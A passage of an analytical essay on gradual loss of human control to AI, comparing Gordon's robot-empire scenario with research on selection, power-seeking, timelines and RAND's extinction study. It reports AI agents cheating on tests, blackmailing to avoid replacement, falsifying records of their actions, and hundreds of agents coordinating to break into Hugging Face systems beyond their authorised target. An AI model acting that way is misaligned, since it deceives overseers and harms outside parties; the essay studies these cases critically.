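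The government has also gained leverage. Most of what households spend now comes from benefits, which the government can threaten to cut off. Doing so would save it money, whereas a government that ruined its workers in the earlier economy would have ruined its own finances. The example doesn't show that the government will behave badly. Voters can still remove it if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers respect the result, but officials and soldiers now have less to fear from ignoring voters.

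Here a policy meant to help has turned an economic loss into a political one. Kulveit and colleagues think this will often happen. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains more say over what they read and believe, which makes it harder for them to criticise the state. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for looser rules and winning public favour. Looser rules then lead to more automation and more profit.

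The same connections can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. But after many people had died from smoking, governments in many countries restricted it, because doctors could publish the evidence and politicians needed the votes of people who had read it. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that AI would weaken this kind of correction faster than people could use it. They give good reasons to expect this, but they don't measure it.

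### The middle of the robot empire

Gordon described much of this gradual loss of control in 2000. In his scenario, owners connect their robots for the same reason that managers in Critch's scenario adopt their software, and the robots win scarce resources as Kulveit and colleagues expect automated industries to.

The resemblance extends to culture and politics. Midway through the Millennium Project's story, people still live comfortably but no longer control either, even though nobody has conquered them. The robots tolerate and pity them. This is relative disempowerment, though the state of the planet suggests some absolute disempowerment too.

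Readers who remember Gordon's story for its priests and commandos can easily miss the gradual loss of human control in it. Gordon gives his robots superior minds and emotions, but the later writers argue that neither is necessary. In their account, a civilisation could end up in the same position with software that has no feelings and only optimises for the next quarter's financial results.

### Owners, voters and regulators

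A natural objection to the idea of gradual loss of control is that machines can do all the work without making the decisions. A landlord who hires someone to manage a building still owns it. Owners could still direct their companies, voters could choose governments, and regulators could forbid whatever does harm. People who regard AI as a normal technology also expect institutions to have time to adapt.

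Owners seem to have the strongest position, since the law lets them dismiss managers and collect profits. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership offers poor protection when an economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and lost its dominance to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, though, and losing dominance is a mild fate compared with losing breathable air. A more serious problem is that an owner who can't understand the business has to trust the AI that explains it. The owner is in charge only if the explanation is honest, and is otherwise in a position like that of Wiener's Roman.

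Most people may lose control even if the machines' owners keep it. If a few hundred shareholders commanded all the machines in a country, people would still be making the decisions, but the other citizens would have lost nearly as much influence as they would under machine rule.

Pensioners do little paid work yet have plenty of political influence, which shows that people don't need to be economically useful to be politically powerful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that those workers run. Nobody knows whether people would keep this influence if everyone were retired.

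Kulveit and colleagues recommend that regulators require human approval for important decisions, tax AI profits, and limit what AI systems may own. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. In one of Critch's versions, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and the stricter countries give in or lose importance. An international agreement could prevent that if the main powers kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest creating AI delegates to argue for people's interests at machine speed, and measuring how many major decisions AI makes. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

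In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the process would never run so smoothly. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of human control but leave out feedback that would slow it. Because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight, he expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

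This is a fair criticism of any account in which people watch their influence disappear and do nothing. It is less damaging to Christiano, who expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be badly aimed. It is also less damaging to Critch, in whose scenario citizens ask for a shutdown but governments refuse because it would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. Conflict could also speed up the loss of control, since a government that fears its own citizens has good reason to buy automated police.

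Much depends on when people object, because they can bargain with their labour only while somebody still wants to buy it. In the invented economy above, a strike is a serious threat while wages provide 60% of revenue and a nuisance once they provide 10%. Gordon's characters wait for centuries to object. Real people would need to object much sooner, and Jedlička gives good grounds for expecting that they would.

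## Whether machines would seek power and act together

Jedlička expects people to fight for their influence, but in 2000 several members of the Millennium Project's panel doubted that machines would have any reason to fight. One reader of the robot empire scenario asked where the machines' goals come from, and whether a madman first has to program one machine to sustain itself. The same reader asked what threatened the machines, if this was about survival of the fittest. The member who asked where the machines in Phoenix would get a need for self-preservation also wondered why it is so often machines that take over after humans. The Millennium Project printed these questions without answers. Gordon's robots get emotions from their makers, but he never explains what those emotions make them want.

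Later writers have suggested three ways machines could come to seek power without a madman designing them to. Selection could favour machines that seek power, machines could seek it as a means to some other goal, or they could learn to seek it from training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Selection among machines

In Gordon's scenario the robots copy themselves and, in time, evolve. The panel member who pointed out that exact copies can't evolve also objected, more persuasively, that evolution needs selection as well as change, and that at first both would have to come from the robots' human masters. The panel member found it hard to see why the masters would ever permit unplanned variation or give up control of the selection. If people copy a robot more often because it does its job better, people are still directing the evolution.

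Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people could lose that control without deciding to give it up. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs. Developers reuse designs and data, so a new model resembles its predecessors even when they train it from scratch. Customers buy the systems that work best and competitors imitate them, so those systems spread faster than others even if nothing threatens any of them.

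Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things. If it usually escapes detection, the rival grows and other companies copy the design. Hendrycks expects deception and power-seeking to spread in the same way. He calls such systems "selfish", by which he means only that their behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. This definition is very broad. He often counts an AI as selfish if it takes someone's job, a standard that would also cover a tractor that replaces farm workers.

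A small calculation shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose 1% of machines have a trait that makes them copy 5% faster in each generation than the other 99%. The ratio of the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, so the groups are equal when:

1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

| Generation | Share of machines with the trait |
|---|---|
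| 0 | 1% |
| 47 | 9% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 141 | 91% |
| 188 | 99% |

Ninety-four generations take 940 years, nearly all of Gordon's millennium, if owners replace their robots every ten years, but about three months if a software agent copies itself once a day.

According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical study, natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted lineage is rare. Adaptation speeds up if individuals can pass on improvements they acquire during their lives, and can be faster still if they design and choose new variants themselves. Gordon's networked robots can at least pass on acquired improvements, since they share programs that each has adapted.

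The calculation also assumes that every copy inherits the trait and that nobody corrects it. If inspectors find and scrap one in twenty of the faster-copying machines in each generation, the growth factor becomes 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the trait slowly dies out. The same happens if one copy in twenty fails to inherit it. A little correction is therefore enough to cancel a modest advantage, provided that people can recognise the trait and are willing to act. Hendrycks accepts that people could stop the process through worldwide coordination, but he thinks the coordination would have to be unprecedented. A company that scraps its most profitable machines while its rivals keep theirs may go out of business before 94 generations have passed.

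Boudry and Friederich develop the panel member's objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so as intelligent planners take over design and selection. They think domestication is a better comparison for AI. People have bred animals to be docile, and buyers of AI may well prefer obedient systems even in a ruthless market. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things, but he objects that people are still doing the breeding.

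Domestication is a good answer to the idea that replication alone makes machines dangerous. It is a weaker answer to Hendrycks's example, because an AI that breaks the law for its owner may still be obedient. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the forces that decide which systems survive, and these groups want different things. They can also select only for what they can see, and Hendrycks points out that *appearing* useful can help an AI spread just as being useful does. A company may not notice that an AI is making its reports look better than they should, which is harder to detect than a puppy that bites its breeder.

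Buyers may even knowingly give up some control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives, as one example of selfish behaviour, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems whose workings are harder to understand. Many companies would accept that trade-off, and each new generation of systems would leave them less able to select among them.

### Survival as a means

Selection takes generations, but a single machine might have its own reasons to seek power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent this, because it can't win games while it is off. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Omohundro argued that the robot would also try to get more computing power and to keep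 anyone from changing its goals. Bostrom developed these ideas into the thesis of instrumental convergence.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and his co-authors, formalizes part of the idea. It uses simplified problems in which an agent moves between a limited number of situations and receives a reward in each. Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come first, so staying on is the best first move for three goals in four. With 99 other outcomes, it is best for 99 goals in 100. The proofs give more general conditions under which the best strategy for most goals is to stay on and keep options open.

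The theorems don't show that seeking more power is always the best choice. Turner and his co-authors measure power roughly by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a position scoring 3/4 is less often the best choice than one that leads to a position scoring 2/3.

These proofs cover agents that always choose perfectly, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a much wider class of decision-makers, those that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, but predicts that they will tend to seek power only insofar as they actually optimise the reward they were trained on.

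Philosophers have objected that what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals machines will actually have, because developers don't choose goals at random. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because authors don't choose letters at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are chosen at random, and still finds only a few general biases. Agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their own desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and thinks the biases he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative" and says it relies on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and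 motivation are connected.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over, but they affect the modest claim about coffee less. A machine that pursues a goal over a long period and can plan around obstacles has a reason to avoid being switched off, though it may have better reasons to allow it, such as a goal of doing what its owners want. An AI that answers one question and stops has hardly any reason to do either. Gordon's robots go much further than self-preservation. They hold high office and take most of the scarce resources for centuries, and whether this is instrumentally rational depends on what they were trying to achieve.

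### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training AI, a system tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score usually measures results, so a program that passes its tests gets the same reward whether it solves the problem or exploits a mistake in the tests. Training can therefore teach a system to do either. This is Christiano's gap between what people want and what they can measure, occurring within a single machine. If training rewards cheating often enough, a system may learn to look for ways round the rules in whatever task it is given.

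AI agents now cheat fairly often on hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). METR also examined 44 incidents in which agents had misbehaved. About 25 involved deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Anthropic, an AI developer, documented a case in which an agent considered how a human reviewer would react and widened a margin of error to make a cheated answer "look plausible". The 16% covers only successful runs on long tasks, and the 44 incidents all involved misbehavior, so neither figure measures how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use.

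Systems that improve themselves might make the problem worse. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the risks that an agent's goals will drift from what people intended as it changes, and that it will exploit loopholes in rewards it defined for itself. Researchers are building unplanned variation into these systems, though the panel member couldn't see why people would permit it.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, tested for behavior closer to seeking power than cheating on a test is. Researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

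Sceptics reply that the researchers had closed off most other courses of action and left a compromising secret in plain view. A model trained on a great deal of human writing, including stories about rebellious machines, might simply be continuing a familiar plot. On this reading, the experiment shows that a model can play a blackmailer, which it could do without being dangerous.

Anthropic's researchers partly tested this by asking the model to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised a test. But what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic had seen no such blackmail in real use. Role-play is also only partly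 reassuring as an explanation, because an AI agent with access to real systems can do real damage while playing a part.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents did real damage. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way, although the test's designers didn't intend this.

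*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how some agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another noticed that they shared a store of software and began leaving messages there. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

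The agents worked out within hours how to produce the right flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had got the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags. Instead, they spent days on projects to deceive the scorer they expected. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries.

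The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed online. By the following afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest.

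The investigators used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Sixty-six also showed an interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The main aim was therefore to pass a test, as one would expect from training that rewards scores. But in pursuing that small aim, the agents collected access to other people's computers. Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, although these agents were after the scorer, not control over people.

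The agents showed much less interest in survival. An agent that had seen a flag too early believed that the scorer would fail it whatever it did next, so its run had little left to gain. Other agents urged such "poisoned" agents to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the rest of their runs. One agent that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If survival is only a means, an agent should give it up when it no longer serves the goal, and several of these agents did. This suggests that threatening individual machines may be a poor way to control a group of them.

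A sceptic can point to several artificial features of the attack. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and had given many of them an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The talk of sacrifice and "permadeath" also sounds like a video game.

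But Hugging Face wasn't part of the test, and agents repeatedly noted this in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot". It does seem to be a warning about agents that ignore limits, but it seems weaker as evidence that they want to rule. The cause is also still unresolved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and his colleagues weren't allowed to investigate that.

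### "What one knew, all knew"

Once Gordon's robots join their network in 2235, they share everything and behave as a single group. The closest real case so far is the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents used the message board over several days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of the 1,200 had finished their runs before it began, so these figures don't show that many agents held back. Of the 533 active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the board.

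A few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out. Another took part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great. A third wondered whether emailing a researcher to ask for access would be manipulative, and asked the other agents for consent. Such hesitation seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues looked for it in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so nobody knows how common it was.

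The group was well organised, although nobody had planned it. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Agents marked jobs with owners, asked each other to hold off, and announced plans so that others could veto them. Once, an agent found that a shared file had vanished while its owner was silent. It checked how earlier cases had been handled, announced a countdown, and put up a backup when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it.

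The agents did not behave like a single mind. An agent learned of another's discovery only by reading that agent's post about it. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and nobody ever wrote to the first one. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as agreement. Another found its work overwritten and suspected someone reckless or malicious. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, which would be pointless if they all shared the same knowledge.

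Unlike a crowd of strangers, the copies often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because they were the same model working on similar tasks. But copies can also share mistakes. The belief in a strict scorer spread through the board and sent hundreds of agents after a solution they didn't need. Hendrycks argues that varied groups tend to make better decisions than uniform ones. An empire of identical robots might therefore be unusually united but also easy to mislead, because a trick that fooled one of them could fool the rest.

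The whole account warrants caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Another copy of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents worked together. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report.

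Even so, the attack makes one of Gordon's assumptions more believable. Hundreds of copies can cooperate on a project that their owner has forbidden, with no central mind and little prompting. The attack doesn't show that machines with different jobs would do the same. These agents were taking the same test, and a method of fooling the scorer would have helped nearly all of them.

### Asimov's laws and Love's robots

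In the story Rosaleen Love sent to the Millennium Project, the robots at the Seattle trade talks include sea turtles, police and economists. All of them begin with the three laws that Isaac Asimov, with help from his editor John W. Campbell, first set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others.

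The panel member asked where machines would get a need for self-preservation. The simplest answer, which Asimov's Third Law illustrates, is that somebody might build it in on purpose because robots are expensive to lose. Asimov ranks a robot's survival last, so it should destroy itself if a person orders it to. Omohundro's chess machine has no such ranking, and it protects itself only because nobody thought to tell it not to.

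Love's robots interpret the laws rather than reject them. The economists read the clause about inaction as permission to raise living standards, as economists measure them, in poor countries. The turtles agree in principle to obey orders, but they count ecological destruction and child labour as harm, which would let them refuse an order that a factory owner considered normal. The police have extended the First Law to robots. Each group can claim to be following its makers' rules, but each has ended up with more authority than those makers probably intended.

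More information wouldn't necessarily bring the robots together. Love expects her robots to learn from dialogue, and during a truce the police are eager to hear about the world outside Seattle. But the economists already have access to financial data, maritime law and the state of the oceans, and they still sit on the other side of the building from the turtles. In a note on Gordon's year 2235, Love imagines a collective robot memory that knows what is on every television channel in India while holding a fluent conversation in Japanese. She insists that this memory isn't omniscient, because it has no data on the future, and for the years before about 2050 it has only what people chose to record and how they interpreted it. Robots could share all of that information and still disagree about whether making a cheap shirt justifies killing a reef.

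Love hopes that robots will develop their own ethics, since people mostly refrain from murder because they think it is wrong, not because it is illegal. If those ethics turned out well, they would be more dependable than a list of commands. But the police officers' amendment shows how a decent principle can weaken human control. If switching a robot off against its will counts as injuring it, a robot officer would have to refuse an order to do so, because the First Law outranks the Second. People would then lose the off switch even though the officer had no wish to rule anyone.

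## How long a takeover would take, and what machines would need

OpenAI's agents went from one request for ideas to an attack by hundreds of copies within days. Gordon's robots don't join their network until 2235, and people wait until about 2500 to revolt. Other writers put the decisive events within decades or even years of when they wrote.

### Dates that differ by centuries

| Work | Written | Machines match people | What follows |
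|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | 1997 | 2007–2047 | Machines succeed humanity, no date given |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040–2050 | Robots begin designing their successors |
| Gordon | 2000 | Some time after 2200 | Network in 2235, revolt from about 2500 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2025 | 2027, in AI research | Mass killing in 2030 |

Moravec and Warwick wrote before Gordon did, and Ray Kurzweil had no more information than Gordon, so hindsight doesn't explain the gap. In a comment that his website published with Gordon and Glenn's scenarios in 2002, Kurzweil appealed to his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that technology advances faster and faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. If he is right, a writer who assumes today's pace for the next thousand years will predict that almost everything will happen later than it does.

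Gordon doesn't seem to have derived his dates from anything very firm. In his scenario, nanotechnology is as common as electricity by 2100. In "Still Alive at 3000", which Glenn wrote for the same study, it doesn't become that common until the middle of the millennium. Their dates differ by about four centuries, though both men had read the same hundred pages of answers. A writer who has to cover a thousand years also has an obvious reason to spread events out.

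Even a scenario should explain a wait of more than two centuries. Wireless networks already existed when Gordon was writing, and the owners in his story welcome the connection. A panel member asked why it should take until 2235, but the text includes no answer.

### Measured progress and forecasts

METR, a nonprofit, tracks how long a task AI agents can manage. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, then work out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this "50% time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours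 or more, though it warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would take seven doublings. When that happens depends on which estimate of the doubling time is right.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | Late 2027 |
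| 4 to 4.5 months | AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Second half of 2028 |
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | End of 2029 |

These dates are extrapolations far beyond anything METR has measured. They are close together because, when growth is exponential and fast, disagreements about what machines would need change the date only slightly.

A machine with a time horizon of a working year would still be far from able to rule, because it would complete tasks of that length only half the time. A plan with ten such steps would work about once in a thousand attempts if the steps succeeded or failed independently. Governing a country also differs from METR's tasks in that it has opponents and lacks clear goals and a way to score the result.

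The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, checked the story's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the story, Agent-4 appears in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 29 months become about 45, which moves Agent-4 to the end of 2028. The group overestimated the speed of progress by a modest factor, and Gordon's dates would require a much larger slowdown.

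Broader panels of forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. A person who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at about 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median year of 2047 on the same condition. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

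None of these people was asked when machines would take over. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents hid some of their actions and did a good deal to get into real-world systems. They didn't do much to resist shutdown, since many would accept being shut down for a test score.

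### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best case that all this will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is slow. Benchmarks mostly measure progress on the first. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because the exam covers what is easy to test.

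Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent for the slow spread of technology is the electric motor. Factory owners began by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor, and gained little. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work to suit, which took roughly forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too where mistakes can kill people, with good reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, but in use it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms.

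Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Being good at a task doesn't give a system authority over anything, and people can decide how much authority to grant. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying, supervising and checking what AI does. On this view, machine rule would be slow to arrive, and people can also prevent it by limiting the authority they grant well before that point.

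Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that chatbots can spread faster than electric motors did because they need only a web browser rather than a new factory, and that many professionals began using them without waiting for their employers to set a policy. More importantly, the fast part of *AI 2027* requires very little adoption outside OpenBrain, which uses its agents to do its own research.

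The two camps later found they agreed on more than this suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both accepted that AI will behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. They differ mainly over whether such an AGI is coming soon.

The argument that adoption will be slow seems right about hospitals and probably about most companies. It applies less well to systems that don't wait to be adopted. Hugging Face, for example, never chose to give OpenAI's agents access to its machines. Even slow adoption is fast on a timeline that runs to the year 3000. Factories took forty years to adopt electricity, less than a fifth of the time Gordon allows before his robots are networked. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Gordon's gentle opening is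 believable, but it would probably be over by 2100.

### Ruling without bodies

A dictator relies on other people to do physical work such as repairing power stations. They follow his orders because they are paid, are frightened or believe in him. Software could rule in the same way without any robots, and Sable starts out by relying on human helpers.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, the first phase of a physical transformation is human labour directed by AI. A worker with no experience might assemble a pump by following AI instructions through an earpiece, bolt by bolt. AI need not be in charge, since the owner of the pump factory may still decide what gets built. But if AI also made those decisions, machine rule could begin while people were still doing all the physical work.

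A machine ruler that depended on human workers would be vulnerable, because they could stop work. But they would threaten it only if they knew who was giving the orders and could act together, and the ruler would have good reason to keep them divided and well paid. Human rulers have depended on farmers for thousands of years, and farmers have rarely gained power over them. Machines could therefore rule while depending on people, but they would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

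### Chips, power, mines and repair

Machines lose that reason once they can do without human labour altogether. This self-sufficiency is much harder to achieve than ordinary self-replication. A robot arm that assembles other robot arms from a crate of parts is replicating, but somebody still has to make the parts.

Chips are probably the hardest part for a robot economy to make. Making an advanced processor takes hundreds of steps in an extremely clean factory, with very pure chemicals and gases. It also takes circuit-printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes. ASML buys lenses, lasers and thousands of other things from its own suppliers. Because chips weigh so little, a robot economy could make 99% of its parts by weight and still be missing them.

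*Power* would take more than solar panels, which run for years with little attention. Data centres also need electricity at night, storms bring down lines, and somebody has to make new transformers when old ones fail. *Mining* supplies the copper, silicon and iron for all of this, and the ore then has to go through smelters and refineries, which need their own spare parts.

Repair may delay everything else. Robots suit production lines, which repeat the same motion in the same place, but a maintenance engineer may have to crawl behind a leaking pump that someone installed badly decades ago. Moravec observed that calculus was easier for computers than picking up blocks. Software might be able to plan an entire economy years before any robot can repair its equipment.

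Gordon doesn't mention who makes his robots' chips. A machine could leave that work to people if it planned to keep using human labour. To get rid of people, it would need robots that could do all of the work, or a stockpile large enough to last until they had learned the rest. Otherwise its rule might end when its equipment broke down.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

A study from RAND, where Kahn once wrote his war scenarios, reached the same condition by a different route. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, explains the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical that AI could wipe out humanity. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried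 to disprove it by working through how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to.

The team thinks some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and even fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

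RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the report estimated that a few thousand could rebuild the population. Reducing the population to 4,000 would take a death rate of 99.99995%. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and something would have to seek them out. The report could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

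The clearest danger came from climate change caused by certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. People could escape warming from carbon dioxide by retreating towards the poles, but a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's description of this as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". According to the report, it is unclear what part AI would play.

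The RAND team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it or at least not to notice, and keep going without human maintainers. The disease scenario shows why the last requirement matters. Once enough people had died, the team wrote, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down", while survivors would still be scattered about the islands and mountains. An AI that killed nearly everyone before it could maintain itself might lose to those survivors.

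The study is valuable because it makes a vague fear specific enough to check, but its conclusions are narrower than they may seem. The team looked at three known dangers, and a mind much better at science than ours might think of a fourth. The team also noted that the methods could be combined, for example by firing missiles at towns that survived a plague, and that a small group of survivors would be vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

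Vermeer's statement that none of the scenarios could happen by accident also depends on people still being able to intervene. The gases would have to be made in secret because governments would otherwise stop their manufacture. In Critch's production web, governments can see the damage but can't stop it, so it can happen without secrecy or any intent to kill. RAND's first requirement would then be unnecessary, although the companies would still need to run without human workers.

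The discussion in Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* includes the counterargument that an AI would have no need to hurry once it had taken control. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, or have them make the weapons under some pretext. This is a good answer to the problem of isolated communities, because the AI could reach them eventually. It would still need maintainers, but it would have time to build them.

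RAND's four conditions test whether machines could cause human extinction, but machines could rule for a long time without meeting the fourth.

Vermeer doesn't think the danger justifies stopping AI development, since people want the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. The first three would help even if AI never threatened humanity.

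### Robots that build robots

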